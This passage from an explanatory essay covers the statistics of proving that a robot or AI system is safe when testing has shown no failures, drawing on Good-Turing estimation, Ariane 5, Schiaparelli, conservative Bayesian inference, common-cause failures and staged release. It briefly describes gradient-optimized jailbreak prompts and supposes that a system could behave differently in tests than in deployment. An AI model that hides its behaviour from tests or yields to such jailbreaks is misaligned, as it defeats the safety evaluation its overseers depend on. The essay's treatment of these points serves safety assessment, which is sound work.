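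McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. German operators picked three-letter sequences from a book and tended to pick some more often than others, perhaps because the book fell open at a creased page. Turing wanted to know how likely the next sequence was to be one he had already seen. I. J. Good, who worked with him, published the analysis in 1953.

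McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass after n episodes is at most

share of outcomes seen once + 4.56 × √(ln(3/δ)/n)

The formula holds for any distribution of outcomes if the episodes are independent. At 95% confidence, the added margin is about 9 percentage points for 10,000 episodes and 0.9 points for a million. Reducing the margin to one in ten million would take about 8.5 quadrillion episodes. The formula can therefore show that most of what happens in deployment will be familiar, but it cannot rule out a rare catastrophe.

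Two recent papers address narrower questions about the unseen outcomes. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) restricts the Good-Turing count to one region of outcomes, which for the robot could be incidents that involve a person. If the operator picks the region after looking at the data, the paper's error bound grows with how much that choice depends on the data. *Bayesian nonparametric inference for modal missing species and features* (2026) puts an upper limit on the probability of the most likely unseen outcome. This matters because a missing mass of 1% could be one outcome with that probability or a million outcomes with a probability of one in 100 million each. The limit depends on a prior model of how common the outcomes are.

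None of these estimates shows how bad the unseen outcomes are. Suppose two fleets each record 40 kinds of incident exactly once in 10,000 deliveries. Both have an estimated missing mass of 0.4%, because the estimate uses counts and ignores severity. Yet the unseen incidents may all be minor scrapes against walls in one fleet and include a battery fire in a crowded lift in the other.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

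Good-Turing estimates are also unreliable for very small missing masses. If the operator records only whether each delivery was clean, no outcome occurs exactly once in a million clean deliveries, so the estimate is 0 in both the safe world and the dangerous one. The absolute error is at most one in ten million, but the relative error in the dangerous world is 100%.

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, prove that a cleverer estimator cannot fix this in general. No estimator's relative error shrinks towards zero for every distribution as the sample grows. Their proof uses a list of ever rarer outcomes, arranged in pairs:

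1. Each pair is half as probable as the pair before it. Within a pair, one outcome has three quarters of the probability and the other has one quarter, but the estimator does not know which is which.
2. Occasionally a sample contains every outcome up to the first member of some pair, and nothing beyond it. The second member is then missing, along with all the later pairs, whose total probability equals that of the split pair.
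3. If the missing member is the commoner one, the missing mass is 1.75 times the pair's probability. If it is the rarer one, the missing mass is 1.25 times the pair's probability.
4. The sample is the same in both cases, so the estimator returns the same number. It must be wrong by at least a sixth in one of them.

Such samples occur with a probability of at least two in 10,000 at arbitrarily large sample sizes. Mossel and Ohannessian then choose the order within each pair so that the estimator fails repeatedly on a single distribution as the sample grows. The proof shows that more data never eliminates large errors for every distribution. It does not show that such errors are common, because Mossel and Ohannessian made no serious attempt to improve the constants.

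The same result holds for the chance that the next loss will exceed the worst one so far. This is why extreme value theory has to assume that the tail is regular.

The missing mass can be learned when new kinds of outcome keep appearing. Good-Turing's relative error shrinks to zero if the expected number of outcomes seen exactly once grows without limit as the sample grows. This happens when there are very many rare outcomes, as with the words of a language. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed and Battiston, 2018) shows that no estimator converges substantially faster than Good-Turing for one large class of such distributions. Even so, the guaranteed error shrinks no faster than about n^(−α/2), where n is the sample size and α, between 0 and 1, measures how heavy the tail is. At α = 0.5, reducing the error tenfold takes 10,000 times as much data. A robot with only a few ways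 to cause a catastrophe, each of them very rare, does not belong to this class.

### When deployment differs from the test

All these results assume that test and deployment episodes come from the same distribution. If deployment makes a dangerous situation ten times as common, the upper limit on failures in that situation rises tenfold. If the situation had zero probability in the test, no multiple of the test result gives a valid upper limit. A system that can tell tests from deployment may also behave differently in each.

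The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in June 1996, is an example. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the rocket reused a navigation unit from Ariane 4 with almost the same software. One part of that software aligned the sensors before lift-off and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight, although Ariane 5 did not need it in flight. It calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and stored it in a format that could not hold a number above 32,767.

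Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the launch, a number that depended on this speed became too large for the navigation unit's software, and the unit shut down. The back-up unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits, and the rocket broke up.

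Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed each was physically limited or had a large safety margin. That belief was wrong for one of the three on Ariane 5's trajectory. Additional successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because Ariane 4 did not fly that trajectory.

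The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault. Nobody ran one because the unit's specification did not include that trajectory. Developers can sometimes reduce such gaps by collecting data from early users. Jones and colleagues suggest beta tests for language models, but note that these do not cover later changes.

### When optimization leads to untested situations

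A change in policy can also change the conditions the robot meets, even if the streets stay the same. Suppose that under its current policy the robot crosses a tram line in one delivery out of 100,000, and that a million deliveries include ten crossings, all of them safe. Ten safe crossings give a 95% upper limit of 26% on the chance of an accident at each crossing. This hardly matters under the current policy, where such accidents could happen in at most 2.6 deliveries per million.

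Training then produces a policy that crosses the tram line on every delivery because this saves two minutes. The same ten crossings are now consistent with an accident rate of up to 26% per delivery. The data clearly showed that the route was fast but gave little evidence that the crossing was safe.

Optimization can also change the inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output it would normally refuse to give. Wu and Hilton describe a 2023 algorithm by Zou and colleagues that uses gradients to optimize a prompt until it has this effect. Randomly chosen test prompts would almost never include one like it, so a low failure rate on them is weak evidence that the model would withstand an attack. The attacker's search over prompts, like the training of the policy in the tram example, leads to situations that were rare or absent in the test.

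Developers often respond by searching for such inputs and adding them to the training data. Wu and Hilton note that training on inputs found by one search method generally protects poorly against those found by another.

### When the simulator leaves out the cause

A simulator can produce only the failures that its designers made possible. If it omits the mechanism behind a catastrophe, 10,000 runs without a failure put an upper bound of 0.0003 on the simulated failure probability, and 10 million lower that bound to 0.0000003, but the real probability stays the same. Importance sampling and splitting do not help, because they run the same simulator.

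The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander this way in October 2016. The parachute opened about three minutes after the lander entered the Martian atmosphere. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the lander then rotated unexpectedly fast, briefly exceeding the range of the sensor that measured its rotation. The guidance software mishandled the faulty reading and switched off the descent thrusters too early. BBC's *Schiaparelli* reports that the lander hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

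Astronomy Now's *Probe into crash of ESA lander recommends more checks on ExoMars descent* reports that Schiaparelli's designers expected much gentler motion than the lander experienced because the parachute was poorly modelled. Spaceflight101's *Weak Simulations, Inadequate Software & Mismanagement caused Schiaparelli Crash Landing* adds that the statistical simulations included no worst-case scenarios. Because nobody expected the rotation to exceed the sensor's range, the software had no firm specification for how to respond if it did. More simulations with the same parachute model would have made the engineers more confident in the wrong prediction.

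Ariane 5's engineers also ran many simulated flights, including some with equipment failures and bad atmospheric conditions. In those simulations, purpose-built software replaced the two navigation units, so the tests of the complete flight did not include the part that later failed.

### Milder precursors and smooth tails

One reply to the two-worlds argument is that real catastrophes rarely come without milder precursors. A robot that can hit someone hard will usually hit people lightly more often than it hits them hard. The test record from the dangerous world would then contain more light collisions than the record from the safe one.

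This reply is very powerful under the right conditions. Suppose incidents have severity levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each level occurs a fixed fraction as often as the one before. The true fraction is one half, but the operator has to estimate it. Mossel and Ohannessian prove that the missing mass can be learned for this family of distributions, even though their tails are light.

With a million incidents, the operator can estimate the fraction to within about 0.07%. The operator can then estimate the probability of an incident above level 23, which is about one in 8 million, with a relative error of 1.6%. Counting such incidents directly would give a relative error of about 290%, and most samples would contain none. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that the same fraction applies at every level. If the probabilities vary within pairs, as in Mossel and Ohannessian's other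 example, this calculation no longer works.

Forecasts by Jones and colleagues provide some evidence that useful precursors exist in practice. Their precursor was a prompt's small chance of getting a harmful answer, and most of their misuse forecasts were accurate to within a factor of ten for further prompts from the same source.

A forecast of a catastrophe absent from the data can work only if mild and severe failures have the same cause and the tester measures something that changes gradually as failure approaches. The test conditions must also match deployment, and the observed pattern must continue beyond the data.

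The Ariane 5 fault did not meet the second condition if engineers looked only at whether the navigation unit worked. The unit would work normally at a value of 32,767 and shut down at a slightly higher one, with no milder malfunction in between. Recording the value itself would have shown how much margin remained, but only under the trajectory the rocket would actually fly.

Several observations would count against relying on precursors:

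- **Forecasts of moderate failures are too low.** The operator can fit the pattern to light incidents and use it to predict moderate ones. If the predictions are too low, as in Schwarzer and Niekum's test on real prompts, the pattern has already failed. An accurate forecast supports the pattern only over the range it covers.
- **Severe accidents have causes that never appear among the mild ones.** The earlier example of bumps and brake faults is one such case, and accident investigations can reveal others.
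- **A change reduces mild incidents but not severe ones.** Suppose a new wall sensor halves the number of bumps while emergency stops near pedestrians stay as common as before. The number of bumps is then a poor guide to the danger to pedestrians.
- **New kinds of incident keep appearing.** A high Good-Turing estimate means that the record does not yet include many of the things that can happen, and some of them may have no precursor in it. A low estimate is weaker evidence in the other direction, since a million clean deliveries in the dangerous world give an estimate of 0.

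## What evidence can support a safety claim when no failure has been observed?

A clean test record is consistent with both a safe robot and one that causes a catastrophe every ten million deliveries, so an operator needs other evidence to tell them apart. Engineers who build aircraft controls and nuclear shutdown systems have long had this problem, because their customers and regulators ask for failure rates too low to confirm by testing.

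### One failure in a billion hours

A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this isn't excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of such a failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

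Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate the test time for a target failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average. Observing the first failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

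Finding and fixing bugs doesn't shorten the wait enough. Littlewood and Strigini cite an experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the goal after 23 fixes, but the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. They also mention data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error once in about 5,000 years of running.

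Systems that receive inputs infrequently are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and a tester can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. Flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so testers can't save time this way.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that an assessor who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give even odds that the system will run for another t hours without one. For this assessor, even odds of a billion failure-free hours require a test of a billion hours. If the goal is a million hours and the test lasts only 1,000, the assessor must already believe before the test that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

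### Combining a clean record with a prior belief

Bayesian inference makes that initial belief explicit. The assessor starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value of p, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors know enough to justify a complete prior, and with no failures in the data, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the prior that they had to invent.

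In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a partial belief rather than a full prior, such as 90% confidence that p is at most one in 100,000. Many priors are consistent with this belief, and the assessor uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the safety claim.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work out this least favourable prior. Let p1 be the developers' goal, which is stricter than the tolerated value p0, and let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that p is at most p1. For a clean record, the least favourable prior allows only two values of p. It puts probability θ on p1, the worst value that meets the goal. It puts the rest just above p0, because the unsafe robots most likely to produce a clean record are those that barely miss the standard. After n clean episodes,

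confidence that p is at most p0 = θ(1 − p1)^n / [θ(1 − p1)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p0)^n]

Suppose a delivery robot may violate a constraint on at most 1 in 1,000 deliveries, and we are already 90% confident that its true rate is no more than 1 in 100,000. Then 755 deliveries without a violation are enough for 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Without that prior belief, it would need 2,995.

Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the death rate of self-driving cars. The limit is the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the developers' goal is one-hundredth of that rate. Zhao and colleagues give the results for prior confidence of 10% and 90%, and the other results come from the formula.

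| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 80% | 144 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |
| No prior belief (Kalra and Paddock) | 275 million |

For a fleet that had driven Waymo's 271 million miles without a death to pass, the assessor's prior confidence would have to be at least slightly above 50%. The 95% here is the assessor's own probability that this car is safe, unlike an ordinary confidence level.

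No number of miles without a death can support a limit stricter than p1, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below it. A death also increases the required mileage far more than in a test without a prior. With 90% prior confidence, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion by the same method, compared with a rise from 275 million to 435 million without a prior. The increase is larger because the stated belief allows cars that meet the goal to have as little as one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If they are that safe, a death is nearly impossible for a car that meets the goal, so it is strong evidence that the car does not.

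### What could justify the prior

With 90% prior confidence, the car needs to drive only a quarter of the miles, so the assessor has to justify the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a separate safety system that can bring the car to a safe stop. Such a system can be simple and avoid machine learning, so engineers can verify it by established methods. The assessor would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no dangerous faults.

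Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much a good track record is worth. If a development method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds again is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If all eight earlier projects met their safety goals, the estimated probability that the next one will is 90%. But the assessor has to know that the earlier projects succeeded. Showing by driving alone that one earlier car met the goal of 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles would take about 27 billion miles without a death, or 100 times Waymo's total. The delivery robot's goal is one injury in 100,000 deliveries, so 300,000 deliveries without an injury by each of eight earlier models would be enough, and a company could collect that much evidence.

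The earlier projects must also resemble the new one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects. They ask, for example, whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building electronic flight controls. Ariane 5's navigation software had a good record on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a different trajectory.

### Doubts about independence

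The formula also assumes independent tests. Salako and Zhao's model, which an earlier section used for clustered failures, includes an extreme case in which the first test's result determines all the others. Salako and Zhao (2022) point out in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that a robot with p = one in 10,000 would then pass a test of any length with probability 0.9999.

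If an assessor gives positive correlation between tests any chance, a long enough clean record can provably reduce confidence instead of raising it. Suppose the assessor is 75% confident that the probability of failure per test is at most one in 100,000, wants to show that it is at most one in 10,000, and gives positive correlation a 5% chance. In the model used for the proof, the conservative confidence peaks at about 90% after 35,000 clean tests. It then falls to 9% after 500,000 and to less than 0.1% after a million. By then, if the tests were independent, even a robot that only just met the goal would almost certainly have failed at least once, so the least favourable explanation of the record is that the tests all repeated one outcome.

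Salako and Zhao treat such a decline as a reason to check the test, because the cases may have been too easy or the program that judges the results may have missed failures. In their nuclear and vehicle examples, the decline disappears if the assessor can justify some confidence that the system has no faults. With 70% confidence in a perfect system and 5% in positive correlation, confidence in the claim levels off at 0.70/0.75, or 93%. Further testing could not raise it to 95%, so the assessor would need other evidence against correlation.

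In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) emphasize that a prior that is conservative for one question may be optimistic for another. Suppose the delivery robot has completed 100 clean deliveries. The two-valued prior above gives an average p of about one in 10,000. The prior that maximizes this average puts the remaining 10% near p = 0.01 and gives four in 10,000.

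### Near misses and shared causes

A causal model can also provide evidence by dividing a violation into events common enough to count. Suppose the robot can injure someone only if its camera misses a person and its bumper sensor then fails to stop it in time. If the camera misses a person in one delivery out of 100,000, and the sensor fails in one out of 1,000 such cases, an injury happens once in 100 million deliveries.

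A near miss is a case in which the camera misses someone and the sensor stops the robot. Counting near misses in ordinary operation adds little to counting injuries. In 30 million deliveries, the camera would miss someone about 300 times. If the sensor stopped the robot every time, the rule of three would put the sensor's failure rate below 1%, and therefore the injury rate below one in 10 million. Applying the rule directly to 30 million deliveries without an injury gives the same limit.

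The operator can test the sensor separately by switching off the camera on a test track and moving a dummy into the robot's path 3,000 times. If the sensor stops the robot every time, the upper limit on the sensor's failure rate drops to 0.1%, and the limit on the injury rate drops to about one in 100 million. Showing the same limit directly would take 300 million deliveries without an injury. However, the injury limit assumes that the sensor is no more likely to fail after a real camera miss than after an artificial one. Heavy rain might break this assumption by affecting both devices.

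Even a small shared cause of failure can make a calculation that assumes independence greatly underestimate how often safeguards fail together. If two safeguards each fail once in 100,000 hours, independently of each other, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if 1% of each safeguard's failures come from a fault in their common power supply, which disables both, they will fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

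Butler and Finelli use the same rates for separately written programs that check one another. They warn that 100 years of testing would most likely reveal no joint failure. The chance of seeing none is about 92%, so a tester could easily conclude that the programs fail independently.

Programs written by separate teams don't necessarily fail independently either. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each processed a million inputs and failed on an average of 0.07% of them. Joint failures were much more common than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every team. Suppose 1% of inputs are difficult, and each program fails on 7% of those and no others. Each program then fails on 0.07% of all inputs. But even if the teams never communicated, two programs fail together 100 times as often as they would if their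 failures were independent.

### Searching for failures and proving their absence

A tester can look for failures instead of waiting for them, using an adversarial search that tries many combinations of conditions in a simulator and keeps adjusting those that come closest to causing harm. Suppose the search finds that the robot hits a child who runs out from behind a van while low sun shines into the camera. This case disproves any claim that the robot never hits a child in the simulator, but it doesn't show whether the situation arises once in 1,000 deliveries or once in a trillion. To estimate that frequency, the tester needs the real probabilities of the conditions, which importance sampling also requires.

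A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the search may be poor. The tester can measure its quality by planting known faults. If it finds all 20 planted faults, the 95% upper limit on its chance of missing a similar fault is 14%. If an assessor put the chance of a fault at 20% before the search and takes 14% as the chance of missing it, a search that finds nothing should lower the estimate to about 3%. But real faults may be harder to find than the ones testers plant.

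Repairing a fault also changes the tested system. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failures.

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every case within a model. Suppose engineers prove that a robot moving at 2 metres per second always stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle 3 metres ahead. Their model gives the robot 0.2 seconds to react and a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, so it needs

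(2 × 0.2) + 2² / (2 × 2) = 1.4 metres

On ice, the deceleration might drop to 0.4 m/s², and the robot would need 5.4 metres to stop. The proof is valid but doesn't apply to an icy street. Similarly, the verified hill-climbing controller reached its guaranteed score only if the car began at rest.

Littlewood and Strigini also point out that a proof may contain an error, whether a person or a program produced it. They expected better techniques to reduce such errors greatly, but saw no comparable remedy for a mismatch between the model and the world. In 1993 they thought no practical software problem was yet simple enough for a proof to give nearly complete assurance. By 2009, Klein and colleagues had proved that the code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, matches its specification, but they had to assume that the compiler and the hardware work correctly.

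### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Engineers often combine all this evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument for a safety claim. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) provide templates for systems that use machine learning. Their templates require the writer to list reasons why the claim might be false, such as a missing hazard or inadequate tests, and to adjust the stated confidence to account for them. They say that how to calculate this adjustment is still a research question, and that it often depends on judgement.

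For very small risks, the adjustment can matter more than the original calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg make this argument in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper about disasters with low probability and high stakes. An argument that puts a risk at one in a billion gives the probability of disaster only if the argument is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

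Suppose a safety argument calculates a risk of one in a billion, but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The possibility of error then adds a risk of one in a million, 1,000 times the calculated risk. Refining the calculation to give one in a trillion would barely change the total, but having another team check the argument could reduce it substantially.

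Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the underlying theory, the model and the calculation. An estimate of the robot's stopping distance could use the wrong law of friction (a theory error), wrongly assume a dry street (a model error) or contain an arithmetic mistake (a calculation error).

The second term depends on the risk if the argument is unsound, which is usually the least certain number in the formula. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. If the risk without the argument were only one in a million, the second term would be one in a billion, about the same as the calculated risk. Ord and colleagues discuss the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. An error in a safety argument for the collider would not make that disaster likely, but the argument would no longer support an extremely small probability.

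A second safety argument helps most if it relies on different assumptions and measurements from the first.

### Releasing a system in stages

Some errors in a safety argument will appear only in use, so an operator may begin with a few robots and add more as their record grows. Ordinary confidence limits don't account for daily checks, but sequential tests, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, let the operator check after every delivery.

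Suppose the tolerated violation probability is 0.001 and the operator hopes that the true value is 0.0001. The operator starts with a score of 1 and updates it as follows:

- After a clean delivery, multiply the score by 0.9999/0.999.
- After a violation, multiply it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1.

If p is 0.001 or more, the average score never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. The operator can therefore certify the robot with 95% confidence as soon as the score reaches 20, no matter how often anyone looked at it. Reaching 20 takes 3,327 clean deliveries, 11% more than the fixed test. Each violation adds about 2,560 deliveries to the requirement but doesn't end the test.

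The score applies to one version of the robot under one set of conditions, and a staged release usually changes both. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far failure-free miles in one city can support a safety claim about another. They start with a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is just enough to support the claim in the first city, given 90% prior confidence that the car meets the safety goal.

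| Confidence that the second city is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death in the second city |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The same figures apply to a software update that the assessor believes is no worse than the old version. At 80%, the car needs more miles in the second city than it did in the first, because the assessor stated a strong belief about its safety in the first city but a weaker one about how the second city compares.

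Releasing a system in stages works well when the operator can recover from a failure. If a robot causes one injury in 10 million deliveries, releasing it immediately for a billion deliveries would cause 100 injuries on average. An operator who expands gradually and stops after the first injury may prevent nearly all the others.

If the first failure is an irreversible catastrophe, stopping afterwards is too late to prevent it. If each delivery has a one in 10 billion chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a billion deliveries is 9.5%, whether the operator makes them in one month or over ten years. A slow release can lower that chance only if a warning in the early stages, such as a near miss, leads the operator to stop or repair the system in time.

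Harm that takes time to appear also weakens the case for staging. If the operator learned of each injury six months after it happened, a fleet making a million deliveries a day would complete about 180 million more deliveries before the operator knew of the first one. At a rate of one injury per 10 million deliveries, those deliveries would cause about 18 more injuries.
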